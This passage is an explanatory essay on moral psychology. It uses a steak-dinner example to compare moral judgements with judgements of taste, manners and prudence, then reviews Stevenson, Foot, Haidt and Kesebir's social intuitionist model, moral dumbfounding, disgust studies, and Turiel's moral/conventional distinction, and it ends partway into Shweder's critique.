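# Moral intuitions and other value judgements: Haidt and Kesebir's account and the study of moral disagreement

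## What kinds of value judgement there are

A value judgement is a judgement that something is good or bad, or better or worse, by some standard. Moral judgements, such as that a lie was wrong or that a neighbour is a decent person, are one kind. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about whether and how they differ from other kinds. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Selin Kesebir gave one answer in "Morality", a chapter in the 2010 edition of the *Handbook of Social Psychology*, where they treat moral judgement as coming mainly from quick feelings and only secondarily from reasoning. In *Moral Psychology*, an annotated list of his papers, Haidt calls the chapter his most complete statement of what morality is and why people disagree about it.

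When a host serves steak, five guests might object in ways that illustrate the different kinds of value judgement. One guest says steak raises cholesterol. Another says it tastes bad. A third points out that the host is eating it with the wrong fork. A fourth, a friend who knows about the host's heart trouble, says it is unwise for the host to eat it. The fifth says eating it is wrong because an animal suffered and died for it.

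### Five objections to a steak

The guest who mentions cholesterol makes a judgement of fact, a claim about how things are that a laboratory could check. It is not yet a value judgement, because someone with no fear of heart disease could accept it and still want more of the food.

The other four guests judge the meal, or the eating of it, by a standard. The guest who dislikes the flavour judges by taste, a standard that philosophers usually call aesthetic and extend to how things look and sound. The remark about the fork is a judgement of manners. It rests on a convention, a rule that binds only because a group or an authority has adopted it, so the same fork might be right at a table with other customs. The worried friend makes a judgement of prudence, which measures conduct by the interests of the person who acts. The guest who speaks for the animal makes a moral judgement. Here the standard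 includes the welfare of somebody other than the host, though it is disputed whether all moral judgements are about harm to others.

Calling that last remark moral does not mean it is correct. The entry on morality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a normative sense of the word, for what is good or bad, from a descriptive sense, for what people judge to be good or bad. Psychologists nearly always use the descriptive sense, by which a guest who defends the steak on principle is also making a moral judgement.

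Readers can tell these kinds apart when given clear-cut examples written for the purpose. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, use almost the same division but add judgements of evidence, such as the judgement that a conclusion is unjustified. For their experiments, they wrote pairs of short phrases and asked five people, who did not know the intended kinds, to rate how far the difference within each pair was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. The pairs they kept as moral averaged 2.8, and those they kept under prudence, manners, taste and evidence averaged 0.2. They dropped pairs where the ratings did not support the intended label, which widens the gap a little, but they kept 187 of 202.

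A dinner guest who pushes the plate away and says "this is bad" could be making any of the four value judgements, or several at once. Someone who gave up meat for their heart may come to refuse it for the animals' sake without noticing the change. In *Facts and Values*, the American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson (1963) tried to distinguish moral approval from liking by the feelings that go with each. Someone who merely likes a thing is pleased when it prospers and disappointed when it does not, while someone who morally approves of it feels a rich security when it prospers and indignation or shock when it fails. If the same holds for dislike and disapproval, a guest served a tough steak is sorry to have got it, while a guest who is thinking of the animal is shocked that the others go on eating. Stevenson called his own examples rough and inaccurate, and they are. People get indignant about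 table manners, and many who think eating meat is wrong sit calmly next to a steak.

In her 1972 article *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, the philosopher Philippa Foot sorts the judgements by what would oblige a speaker to take them back. If you tell a traveller that he should catch a certain train because you believe he is going home, you will withdraw the "should" when you learn that he is going somewhere else. Similarly, the worried friend's advice loses its support if the host's heart turns out to be sound. But the guest who speaks for the animal does not have to withdraw anything on learning that the host loves steak and does not care about cattle.

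Moral rules apply to people regardless of what they want, but so do rules of etiquette. Foot's example is the rule that a person should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, which applies even to people who think it is nonsense. Similarly, a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not apologise on hearing that the member resigns tomorrow. Testing whether a rule applies regardless of what a person wants therefore separates morality from prudence, but not from etiquette.

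Defenders of a deeper difference usually answer that moral considerations give everyone a reason to act, whereas someone may reasonably see no reason to care about etiquette. This is roughly what Immanuel Kant meant by calling moral commands categorical. Foot could find no proof of it. She thought that a man who sees no reason to be moral is a villain but does not contradict himself, and she suspected that morality feels inescapable largely because people teach it so strictly. She did grant one difference, that moral judgement concerns motives as well as conduct. Someone who gives alms to win praise is not being charitable, whereas a guest who uses the right fork only to impress the host has still followed etiquette.

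Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, distinguish several kinds of moral judgement: simple evaluations ("that's bad"), judgements about what a norm permits or forbids, judgements that an act was wrong, and judgements of blame and of character. People make simple evaluations fastest. When they judge blame, they consider more information, such as whether the host knew how the farm treated its cattle. Two guests can therefore agree that serving the steak was wrong and still disagree about how much to blame the host, and a researcher who asks only one of these questions may miss the disagreement.

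### Disagreeing in belief and disagreeing in attitude

Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other's belief alone, as when two doctors dispute the cause of an illness. People disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, so that both cannot be satisfied, and neither is content to let the matter rest. Stevenson's example is two men who plan to dine together, one of whom wants to go to a restaurant that the other dislikes.

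A clash of attitudes is easy to confuse with a dispute *about* attitudes, which is a disagreement in belief. Stevenson remarked that people can have opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds. Similarly, two guests who argue over whether most of the country approves of eating beef disagree in belief, but they may both approve of eating it themselves.

Most arguments about value involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's main example, a union says that workers ought to be paid more and the company disagrees. The two sides may hold different beliefs about the cost of living or the company's earnings. But Stevenson thought that their disagreement in attitude controls the argument, because it determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will accept this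 but call it irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's mind about wages now. If the company comes round to the higher wage, the union stops arguing about living costs, even though the two sides never agreed on them. If they agree on every fact but still want different things, neither considers the argument finished.

The quarrel over the animal follows the same pattern. Whether cattle feel pain and how this one died are questions of fact whose answers could change a guest's attitude, unlike the price of beef in 1950. Stevenson held that the guests might still disagree about the steak even if they agreed on every fact anyone could think of, because temperament, upbringing or social position could make their attitudes differ. He claimed only that this was possible and declined to guess how often it happens.

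Philosophers have since looked for real cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes Richard Brandt's 1954 study of the Hopi, which found that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways Brandt could not trace to different beliefs about the facts. It also describes research by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on the American South, where a "culture of honor" permits harsh responses to small insults. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively suggest that this difference from the North would probably survive full information. But many moral disputes do rest on factual disagreement, as when people disagree about the death penalty because they expect it to have different effects. *Moral Disagreement* concludes that confident estimates of how much disagreement would remain are premature, partly because there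 is no agreed list of what counts as an error in moral thinking. That seems right, so Stevenson's question remains largely unresolved.

Stevenson's distinction separates fact from value in general, not just moral value. He also illustrates it with two people who cannot agree whether to go to the cinema or the symphony. Like the union and the company, they argue by offering facts that might sway the other (Garbo is in the film, Toscanini is conducting).

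The requirement that neither side be content to let the matter rest may do more to set morality apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* reports the philosopher Michael Ridge's objection that two people who have never heard of each other can surely disagree. The entry answers that being in a state of disagreement is different from having a disagreement, and that Stevenson was interested in the second. The guest who finds the steak tough and the neighbour who finds it delicious normally let their difference rest. Psychologists can measure whether people find moral differences harder to leave alone than differences of taste.

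### Why philosophers describe the same dispute differently

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, who thinks that eating meat is morally wrong, and Eric, who denies it. Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. On their view, Jane and Eric are like two people who dispute whether the Earth is more than four thousand years old, and at least one of them is mistaken. Non-cognitivists, including Stevenson, hold that a moral judgement is fundamentally an attitude such as disapproval. On their view, Jane and Eric are more like the two men choosing a restaurant, although more is at stake.

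Non-cognitivists think Jane is expressing her feelings without reporting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* compares this to booing something instead of saying that one dislikes it. If Jane were only reporting that she disapproves of meat-eating, and Eric that he does not, both reports could be true and they would not be disagreeing. G. E. Moore raised this objection against theories that treat moral claims as reports. If Jane were booing meat-eating and Eric were cheering it, their responses would conflict.

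Stevenson supported non-cognitivism by imagining a man who says he is fully persuaded that what he did was wrong and is keener to do it again for that very reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we would hardly take his agreement seriously, because we wanted him to share our disapproval as well as our words. Cognitivists can point to sentences that use "wrong" without expressing disapproval. A guest who says "if eating steak is wrong, then serving it is wrong too" has not condemned eating steak, yet "wrong" seems to mean the same thing as when Jane says it. Non-cognitivists have answers to this, but they are elaborate, and the dispute is still open.

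Psychologists can study moral disagreement without settling this debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides largely agree on which cases are moral disagreements, and both can accept that such cases usually involve clashing desires and often stem from different beliefs about the facts.

### From reasoning to intuition

The psychologists who made moral judgement a field of research studied it as reasoning. *Morality*, Haidt's short history from 2008, starts the main line of this research with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who published his work on the subject in 1932. (Haidt and Kesebir's later chapter has the same title.) Piaget thought that young children regard adult rules with an almost mystical respect. In his view, when children begin to play games without adults, they learn to respect rules out of respect for one another, and then work out ideas of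 fairness.

In the 1960s Lawrence Kohlberg sorted moral judgements into stages according to the reasons people gave for them. He presented children with dilemmas and scored their reasoning. In the best known, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. At the lowest level, an act is wrong because it leads to punishment. At the next, it is wrong because it breaks society's rules. At the highest, which many adolescents never reach, a person judges those rules by abstract principles of justice. A guest who objects to eating steak for fear of a scolding from vegetarian friends therefore ranks lower than one who argues from a principle about suffering, although both say that eating it is wrong. Kohlberg assumed that the people he interviewed were reasoning, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* observes, and he studied how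 well they did it.

In the 1990s another line of research formed around emotions and intuitions, drawing on evolutionary theory, neuroscience and social psychology. Haidt became its best-known advocate with a paper in 2001. The central idea, which he explains by comparison with taste, is that people see that an act is wrong much as they see that a thing is beautiful, quickly and without working it out, and make up reasons afterwards when someone asks them why. If so, the guest who objects for the animal's sake and the guest who dislikes the flavour reached their verdicts in much the same way, and what makes one verdict moral must be something other than how it was reached.

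Haidt is himself part of the history he describes. Malle and Robbins add that several researchers have since questioned the evidence for intuition and produced new evidence that reasoning matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the prevailing view as a hybrid, in which people make many everyday moral judgements instantly but can reason their way to new ones when a case is hard or an argument persuades them.

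Three questions remain about the dinner. What makes the objection about the animal moral, if Foot's test groups it with the judgement about the fork and Haidt's comparison groups it with the judgement about the flavour? Do people who disagree about the animal treat the dispute, and each other, differently from people who disagree about forks or cholesterol? Can AI systems, which learn from what people write, tell these judgements apart and reproduce how people divide over them?

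## Haidt and Kesebir's account of moral intuition

Haidt had defined moral intuition in print at least twice before he and Kesebir wrote their chapter. The later definition, in his 2007 *Science* review *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology*, describes moral intuitions as "fast, automatic, and (usually) affect-laden processes", meaning that they run by themselves and normally carry some feeling. They produce a sense of good or bad, or of liking or disliking, about someone's actions or character. The person judging is not aware of having looked for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion.

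Haidt wrote the definition to separate intuition from reasoning, not to separate moral judgements from judgements of taste, manners or prudence. He does not list which of those each phrase rules out, but readers can infer most of this from the wording and so see how far they can use the definition to distinguish the guests at the steak dinner.

### What each phrase rules out

The word "fast" rules out verdicts that take time. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, cites experiments in which people began to evaluate words, faces and photographs within a quarter of a second of seeing them. Someone who compares two mortgages to see which is wiser takes much longer, so many prudential judgements fall outside the definition. But both prudential and moral judgements can be fast or slow. A driver who sees ice may feel at once that overtaking would be stupid, and a juror may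 need three days to decide that the defendant behaved disgracefully.

"Automatic" means that the process starts without the person intending to start it. This excludes deliberate evaluation, such as marking an essay against a list of criteria or scoring a steak for texture and seasoning. A food critic's wince at the first mouthful of steak, however, would count as an intuition.

The phrase about affect does not strictly rule anything out, because it includes the word "usually". Haidt took the idea that feeling comes first from the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who argued in 1980 that people evaluate whatever they perceive before they think about it. Many psychologists disliked Zajonc's contrast between affect and cognition because it seemed to imply that feelings do not involve processing information. Haidt therefore contrasted two kinds of cognition, intuition and reasoning, and an intuition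 in his sense is not simply an emotion.

The definition requires a good-or-bad feeling, which rules out quick recognition of facts. A dinner guest can instantly recognize the man across the table as her cousin without evaluating him. But the definition also accepts feelings of liking and disliking, so it does not draw Stevenson's distinction between morally approving of something and merely liking it.

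The phrase about a person's actions or character does the most to separate moral intuitions from other evaluations. It excludes reactions to the flavour of the meat, a sunset or a cheap umbrella. However, a guest who feels a flash of disdain when the host uses the wrong fork has a fast, automatic, unpleasant feeling about something a person did, and so does someone who hears a neighbour singing flat. On the 2007 wording alone, both feelings would be moral intuitions.

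Haidt's 2001 paper closes part of this gap. He defines a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, and he defines moral judgement separately, without trying to list the features that every moral judgement must have. He starts from the observation that people in every society evaluate one another's actions, and that these evaluations affect how they later deal with one another. Some evaluations concern skill in a particular practice, such as calling a woman a daring chef. Moral evaluations measure people against virtues that a culture or subculture expects of everyone or of a category of people, such as generosity in the head of a lineage. People who fall short face criticism, ostracism or some other punishment.

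Nobody has to be a daring chef or sing in tune, so this excludes judgements of skill. The fork is a harder case, because in some circles everyone is supposed to know about forks and people criticise those who do not. Haidt says that he left a large grey area on purpose, and he gives diet as an example. Most philosophers would not count eating low-fat food as a moral virtue, but health-conscious groups regard people who eat cheeseburgers and milkshakes as morally inferior to those who eat salad. In such a group, the guest who mentioned cholesterol might be condemning the host.

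The last phrase, about having no awareness of steps, rules out reasoning. For Haidt, moral reasoning is conscious mental activity that transforms information about people to reach a moral judgement, and at least a few of its steps must be conscious. An intuition may have steps too, but only the result reaches awareness. The phrase therefore excludes a verdict on Heinz and the stolen drug that an adolescent works out from a principle of justice, but not a chess player's sense that a position is bad or a shopper's instant dislike of a sofa.

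### The likeness to taste

Everything in the definition except the phrase about persons fits a reaction to flavour. Haidt does not regard this as a defect, since he makes the comparison with taste himself. He traces it to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that moral and aesthetic judgements both come from sentiment. In the Pacific Standard interview *Big Ideas in Social Science*, Haidt says that our minds react to something new "as if to aesthetic objects", and that this first reaction limits the reasoning that follows.

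In *A New Science of Morality, Part 1*, a talk from the same year as the chapter, Haidt (2010) gives several reasons for choosing taste as the closest analogy. Tastes are good or bad, and they make us want to approach or pull back. People already talk about morality this way, as when they say an act left a bad taste in the mouth. All humans have the same few taste receptors, but each culture builds its own cuisine, and Haidt thinks that cultures likewise build different moralities on a few shared concerns, which he calls moral foundations. The Chinese philosopher Mencius made a similar comparison some 2,300 years ago, writing that moral principles please the mind as beef, mutton and pork please the mouth.

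Brain research has also not found a process used only for morality. In 2002 Joshua Greene and Haidt reviewed the studies that had scanned people's brains while they considered moral violations or dilemmas. In his list of papers, Haidt summarises their warning that the brain has no specifically moral part and that every region they discussed also plays a role in non-moral processes.

On this account, then, a judgement must be moral because of its object and its social role. The guest who objects on the animal's behalf is judging the host by a standard she thinks the host had to meet, and she may lose respect for the host, whereas the guest who dislikes the flavour is judging the meat, with little consequence for the host. Haidt does not state this contrast, but it follows from his definition of moral judgement together with his comparison with taste.

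The taste analogy is weak where intention matters. A steak tastes the same whether the cook burned it by accident or out of spite, but a shove on a crowded platform is an accident or an assault depending on what the person meant. Haidt accepts that Marc Hauser and John Mikhail's rival analogy, between morality and language, works particularly well for sequences of actions with different intentions behind them. He finds the taste analogy more useful once morality includes more than harm.

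### The six links in one quarrel

Haidt's social intuitionist model describes how such feelings turn into moral argument. It has six links, and one of his examples is a friend telling you how a man called Robert mistreated her. Suppose the friend is called Clara, and Robert drove off from a party and left her to walk home in the dark.

As Clara tells the story, you feel at once that Robert behaved badly. Haidt calls this the intuitive judgement link. If somebody then asks what was so bad about it, you look for reasons and find some: the road has no lights, and he had promised her a lift. You probably do not try to find out whether she had told him to go. This one-sided search, which comes after the verdict and serves to support it, is the post hoc reasoning link.

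You now give your reasons to Tom, a friend of Robert's. This is the reasoned persuasion link, and Haidt expects it to work rarely. When it does work, he thinks, it is because the reasons trigger a new feeling in the listener. Tom is more likely to change his mind because the unlit road makes him picture Clara walking along it than because your argument is valid. Tom may also change his mind merely because people he likes have condemned Robert, even if nobody gives him a reason. This is the social persuasion link. Sometimes it changes only what people say in front of others, but Haidt thinks it often changes what they privately believe.

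These four links are the core of the model. In it, a person's reasons mostly affect other people. Haidt adds two links through which people can change their own minds in private, but he expects both to be less common.

In the reasoned judgement link, Tom reaches a verdict by logic. He might reason that Robert had to collect his sick father, that this mattered more than giving someone a lift, and that Robert therefore acted rightly. Haidt expects this mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. If the intuition is strong, Tom may say that Robert acted rightly while still feeling that he did not. In the private reflection link, Tom puts himself in Robert's place, imagines his father ringing for help and feels sympathy. He then has two conflicting intuitions, and he either follows the stronger one or applies a rule to choose between them.

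A longer argument cycles through the links, first in one person and then in the other. Social persuasion draws the two together if they are friends and pushes them apart if they dislike each other. Haidt expects reasons to have little effect when both start with strong and opposite feelings, as in many arguments about abortion. Reasons may even widen the disagreement, because each side responds by thinking up more support for its own view. He cites a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, in which students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides. The students accepted the findings that supported their views and scrutinised the rest much more closely.

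Haidt also uses the model to explain why Kohlberg found so much reasoning. Kohlberg's interviewers were strangers who challenged every answer, for instance by asking whether Heinz should still steal the drug if he did not love his wife. Friends who gossip about Robert do not challenge each other in this way. Haidt suggests that the interviews created an unnaturally reasoned form of moral judgement, which psychologists then mistook for the normal one.

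In 2001 Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, because much of the evidence for its links came from studies of non-moral judgement. The model describes how people judge and does not recommend that they judge this way. Haidt cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often bring about bad results in public policy.

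The weakest claim in the model is that private reasoning seldom changes a verdict. Haidt acknowledged in 2007 that there were no data on how people revise their first judgements outside the laboratory. In a laboratory study, Greene and colleagues asked people whether they would smother their own crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing a whole group in hiding. People answered slowly, and those who said yes showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which Haidt takes as a sign that they were overriding a flash of horror. This shows that people can reason against an intuition when an experimenter gives them a hard dilemma, but not how often they do so in everyday life.

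### Morality as a restraint on selfishness

Haidt and Kesebir also define morality at the level of a whole society. Their chapter, as quoted in *Hand over Heart Primes Moral Judgments and Behavior*, defines a moral system as a set of things, ranging from shared values and customs to institutions, technologies and evolved features of the mind, that jointly "suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible".

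Haidt and Kesebir define morality by its function, and their definition does not mention harm, rights or justice. A shared fast, a dress code or a court could each belong to a moral system if it helped to hold a group together. A criminal gang that stops its members from robbing one another would also have a moral system, because the definition uses "moral" descriptively and does not require the system to be good.

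Gossip connects the definition to the six links. People in all societies talk about what others have done, so everyone has to be careful how they act, and even more careful about what others think they did. Haidt compares moral reasoning to the press secretary of a secretive administration, who must argue persuasively for policies without knowing where they came from. But gossip also discourages selfishness. In repeated economic games, cooperation rises steeply once players can learn one another's reputations. When you and Clara condemn Robert, you help discourage other drivers from acting as he did.

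Definitions of this kind suit societies better than single judgements. The guest who objects to the death of a steer may ruin the dinner and make the group less cooperative, but her judgement is plainly moral. The rule that a host serves the guests first restrains selfishness well, though most people would call it manners. The function of moral systems may therefore explain why societies insist on certain virtues, but we cannot use it to decide which objections to the steak are moral.

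Haidt and Kesebir tell the history of moral psychology as a fall followed by redemption, which they call a narrative device in the chapter's conclusion. This history explains what they disliked about earlier research. The period before the fall includes the ancient writers on virtue, then Darwin, who thought that competition between groups had helped morality to evolve, and early social scientists such as Émile Durkheim and William McDougall. The fall came in the twentieth century, when many psychologists began to study morality as a set of beliefs and abilities in the heads of individuals, useful for solving "quandaries about helping and hurting other individuals". Evolutionary theorists similarly narrowed morality to strategies that help individuals decide whether to cooperate with strangers. As a result, Haidt and Kesebir argue, many theorists came to regard kindness to strangers as the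 essence of morality.

In his 2010 talk, Haidt made the same complaint using an invented restaurant called The True Taste. It serves only sweeteners, because its owner has discovered that sweetness gives the biggest burst of pleasure. It is losing money but doing better than the salt-tasting bar down the street. Haidt compares the restaurant to theories that reduce morality to welfare, and the bar to theories that reduce it to justice and rights.

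A question in Haidt's 2007 review suggests what such theories leave out. He asks how much somebody would have to pay you to slap a friend in the face as part of a comedy sketch, and how much to slap your father, if each had given permission. Haidt expects people with moral motives to ask for more, on average, to slap their father, although a father who has agreed to the joke suffers no more than a friend who has.

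Haidt recognizes that this history can be told as progress as well as decline. In his 2008 essay, he borrows two plots from the sociologist Christian Smith. In one, people free themselves from unjust and irrational traditions, and in the other they lose the communities that looked after them. Durkheim's worry that people without firm shared rules become miserable fits the story of loss, while Piaget's account of children learning fairness by escaping adult supervision fits the story of liberation. A follower of Piaget could therefore say that psychology lost nothing when it stopped treating obedience as moral. That would be a view about what morality ought to include, whereas Haidt's complaint is about what people do treat as moral. Psychologists still dispute how far people's moral concerns extend beyond harm.

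### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for the social intuitionist model comes from people's responses to a story about a brother and sister. Julie and Mark, who are on holiday from college, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt reports that most people who hear this immediately say it was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the pair used contraception. They say the pair will suffer emotionally, although in the story the two feel closer. Many end up saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is.

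This is moral dumbfounding, which means holding to a moral verdict while failing to find a reason for it that one is willing to defend. Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described it in a 2000 manuscript that they never published in a journal. They interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia, and the interviewer argued against whatever reasons the students gave. Only about a fifth of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable. The interviewer also asked students to do things that raise no obvious moral question, such as sipping juice after a sterilised cockroach had been in it, and students who refused had trouble explaining why. Moral verdicts are therefore also like distaste in that people can be unable to explain them.

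In an earlier study, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) told Americans and Brazilians about other offensive but harmless acts: a family eats its dead pet dog, someone cleans a toilet with the national flag, and a man has sex with a chicken carcass before eating it. Most participants said nobody was harmed, but they usually still called the acts wrong, and wrong everywhere. Whether seeing the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than what they said about harm. The verdicts also varied with culture, and Haidt notes that social classes within each country differed more than the two countries did.

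That last correlation needs some caution, for a reason Haidt himself gives in criticising work by Elliot Turiel and colleagues. They found that people who believed that life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and took this as evidence that the belief produced the judgement. Haidt replied that the judgement might just as well have produced the belief. Similarly, people may be bothered by the sight of an act because they already think it is wrong.

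The main criticism of the Julie and Mark interviews is *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, by Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015). They asked participants whether they believed the story's assurances that no harm was done, and many did not. These participants thought that sex between siblings was likely to damage the siblings or their relationship. Others held that breaking a rule against incest is wrong in itself, which is a reason even if an interviewer will not accept it. When Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who had either kind of reason, they found hardly anyone who was dumbfounded.

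Cillian McHugh and colleagues have defended the dumbfounding effect. In *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding* (2017), they reproduced it in interviews and computer tasks. Some participants admitted that they had no reasons, and others fell back on statements such as "it's just wrong". In *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020), they answered Royzman's criticism by arguing that people who agree with a reason offered by a researcher did not necessarily base their judgement on it. They checked whether participants also mentioned the reason without prompting and, in the case of harm, whether they applied it consistently to other situations. Few people passed all these tests for harm, and dumbfounding reappeared among the rest.

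McHugh and colleagues are probably right that ticking a box proves little, but failing to put a reason into words doesn't prove much either. Most people would condemn a man for driving home drunk even if he arrived safely, because he could not have known that he would. Julie and Mark could not have known that their night together would do no damage, and a student may be responding to that risk but be unable to say so when questioned. Similarly, native speakers often know that a sentence is ungrammatical but can't state the rule. Dumbfounding is good evidence that people have little insight into how they reach some moral verdicts, but weaker evidence that they had no reasons for them. The evidence also comes mostly from stories that Haidt and others wrote about harmless but disgusting acts, which are not typical of moral life.

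### Changing the verdict by changing the feeling

Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) directly tested whether feelings cause moral judgements by using hypnosis to produce a feeling unrelated to the case being judged. They told hypnotisable participants that they would feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a certain word, which was "take" for half of them and "often" for the other half. The participants then read six short stories about wrongdoing, such as taking bribes, and condemned the wrongdoers more harshly when the story contained their word.

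Wheatley and Haidt added a story with no wrongdoing in it, about a student council president called Dan who picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. They expected people who felt disgust to look for something wrong with Dan, fail and drop the matter. Haidt reports that most did, but a third of those who read their disgust word said that Dan had done something wrong to some degree, while nobody in the comparison group did. A few of them gave reasons, such as that he was a "popularity-seeking snob" or seemed to be up to something. It is hard to see how reasoning about Dan could have led to the verdict that he had done wrong. But the result also shows the limits of intuition, since two thirds of those who felt the disgust judged that he had done nothing wrong.

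Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) sat people at a dirty desk, showed them a disgusting video or released a foul smell before asking them for moral judgements. In his list of papers, last updated in 2010, Haidt calls this study the clearest evidence to date that unrelated disgust makes moral judgement more severe.

That evidence has not held up well. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined the results of 50 published and unpublished studies of this kind. On average, disgust raised the severity of judgement by 0.11 standard deviations, which is very small. Studies that found an effect also seemed more likely to have been published, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01, or effectively zero. They considered even 0.11 an upper limit, because many of the experiments had other flaws that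 could have produced a difference.

Landy and Goodwin's result concerns disgust from an outside source, such as a smell in the room. Disgust at the act itself might still affect the verdict, and the model could be correct even if neither kind of disgust does, because Haidt's intuitions need not be emotions. But the result removes much of the support for one of the four lines of evidence that Haidt listed in 2007, that manipulating people's emotions alters their moral judgements. The other three are less direct evidence that the feeling causes the verdict: people react almost instantly to moral violations, their feelings predict their verdicts, and they are sometimes dumbfounded.

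Haidt also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients with damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex. They kept their intelligence and could still say what was right and wrong, but they lost most of their emotional responses and made terrible decisions. These cases are better evidence that feeling matters. However, the damage impaired the patients' decisions in general, so the cases do not point to anything peculiar to morality.

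### Other people's verdicts

The social persuasion link predicts that people will change a moral judgement merely on learning what others think. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They took 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers decide whether they were at fault. One person, for example, had not told their partner that they were a millionaire. The researchers deliberately included many dilemmas on which the forum was closely divided. They counted 54,827 verdicts and used a language model to classify how certain each commenter sounded.

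Each of 2,159 participants read two dilemmas, gave a verdict and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of the forum agreed with them, some saw how many commenters on each side sounded certain, and some saw both. A control group did a different task about the topic of the dilemma. Nobody saw any arguments. Everyone then gave a verdict and a confidence rating again.

In the control group, 5.3% of judgements weakened, meaning that the participant either switched verdicts or became less confident. The rate was 15.9% among people who saw how the forum had divided, 10.6% among those who saw only how certain each side was, and 12.1% among those who saw both. The displays also made some people more confident. Among judgements where the participant's confidence could still rise, it rose in 8.6% of cases in the control group and between 20.9% and 25.9% in the other three groups.

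When participants saw only the division of opinion, 27.3% of judgements weakened among those in the minority, compared with 7.9% among those in the majority. When Chen and colleagues showed only how certain other people were, participants moved towards whichever side sounded surer. When they showed both, participants' judgements still weakened less when people who agreed with them were more certain, but the certainty of opponents no longer had a clear effect. Participants seemed to be reassured by confident allies and not much troubled by confident opponents, which fits Haidt's picture of people who look for support rather than challenges.

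The experiment shows that moral judgements can shift without any argument, as the social persuasion link requires, but it is less clear that they shift by intuition. Someone who learns that 70% of readers disagree has good reason to wonder whether she missed something in the story. One participant wrote that the nearly even split "leaves me a little uncertain either way", which sounds like brief reasoning. Haidt's link also concerns friends and allies, whose approval people need, whereas the readers in the experiment were anonymous strangers on Reddit.

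The study also cannot show whether other people's verdicts influence us more than their reasons do, because none of the groups read arguments. Most judgements did not weaken in any group, and the researchers measured the change only moments after the display. They did not ask about facts or films, so people may give way to a majority just as readily on questions that have nothing to do with right and wrong.

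## Whether moral judgements share a subject: harm, rights or several foundations

Disdain for a guest who uses the wrong fork fits Haidt's definition of a moral intuition nearly as well as anger at cruelty to a steer does. If feelings do not distinguish moral judgements from judgements of manners, perhaps subject matter does. In 1983 the psychologist Elliot Turiel defined moral judgements as "prescriptive judgments of justice, rights, and welfare" that concern how people ought to treat one another. This definition covers cruelty to a steer, at least if animals count, but not the use of the wrong fork.

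### Hitting and pyjamas

Turiel and his colleagues found that four-year-olds can tell justice from the rules of their society, which Kohlberg thought people learn to do late, if at all. The researchers asked children about two sorts of misbehaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* gives an example of each, hitting another child and wearing pyjamas to school.

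The interviewer first asks the child whether the act was wrong, and how wrong. The interviewer then asks whether it would be all right to hit someone if the teacher said the school had no rule against hitting. Another question is whether the act would be all right in a different place, such as a foreign country. Finally, the interviewer asks the child to explain the answer.

*Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) summarises about thirty years of results. Children typically say that hitting is worse than breaking a dress code, that it would be wrong even without a rule against it, and that it is wrong in other places too. Their reason is that someone got hurt. By contrast, they say that wearing pyjamas to school is fine if the teacher allows it. Researchers have found this pattern in children as young as three and a half, in many countries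 and religions, and in autistic children, but not in psychopaths.

Turiel's explanation is that children can see for themselves that hitting hurts, even if a teacher allows it, whereas wearing pyjamas to school is bad only if the school has a rule against it.

This gives Turiel an answer to Foot's suspicion about strict teaching. Adults are also strict about school clothes and table manners, yet children accept that a teacher or another country could change those rules. If Turiel is right, people everywhere also agree on what morality is about. Two guests may dispute whether the steer suffered, but they agree that suffering could make the meal wrong.

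### The widow who eats fish

The anthropologist Richard Shweder doubted that people everywhere make Turiel's distinction. In 1987 he and two colleagues reported that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated many rules about food, clothing and sex roles as binding on everyone. One such rule, which most Americans would regard as an arbitrary local custom, forbids widows to eat fish.

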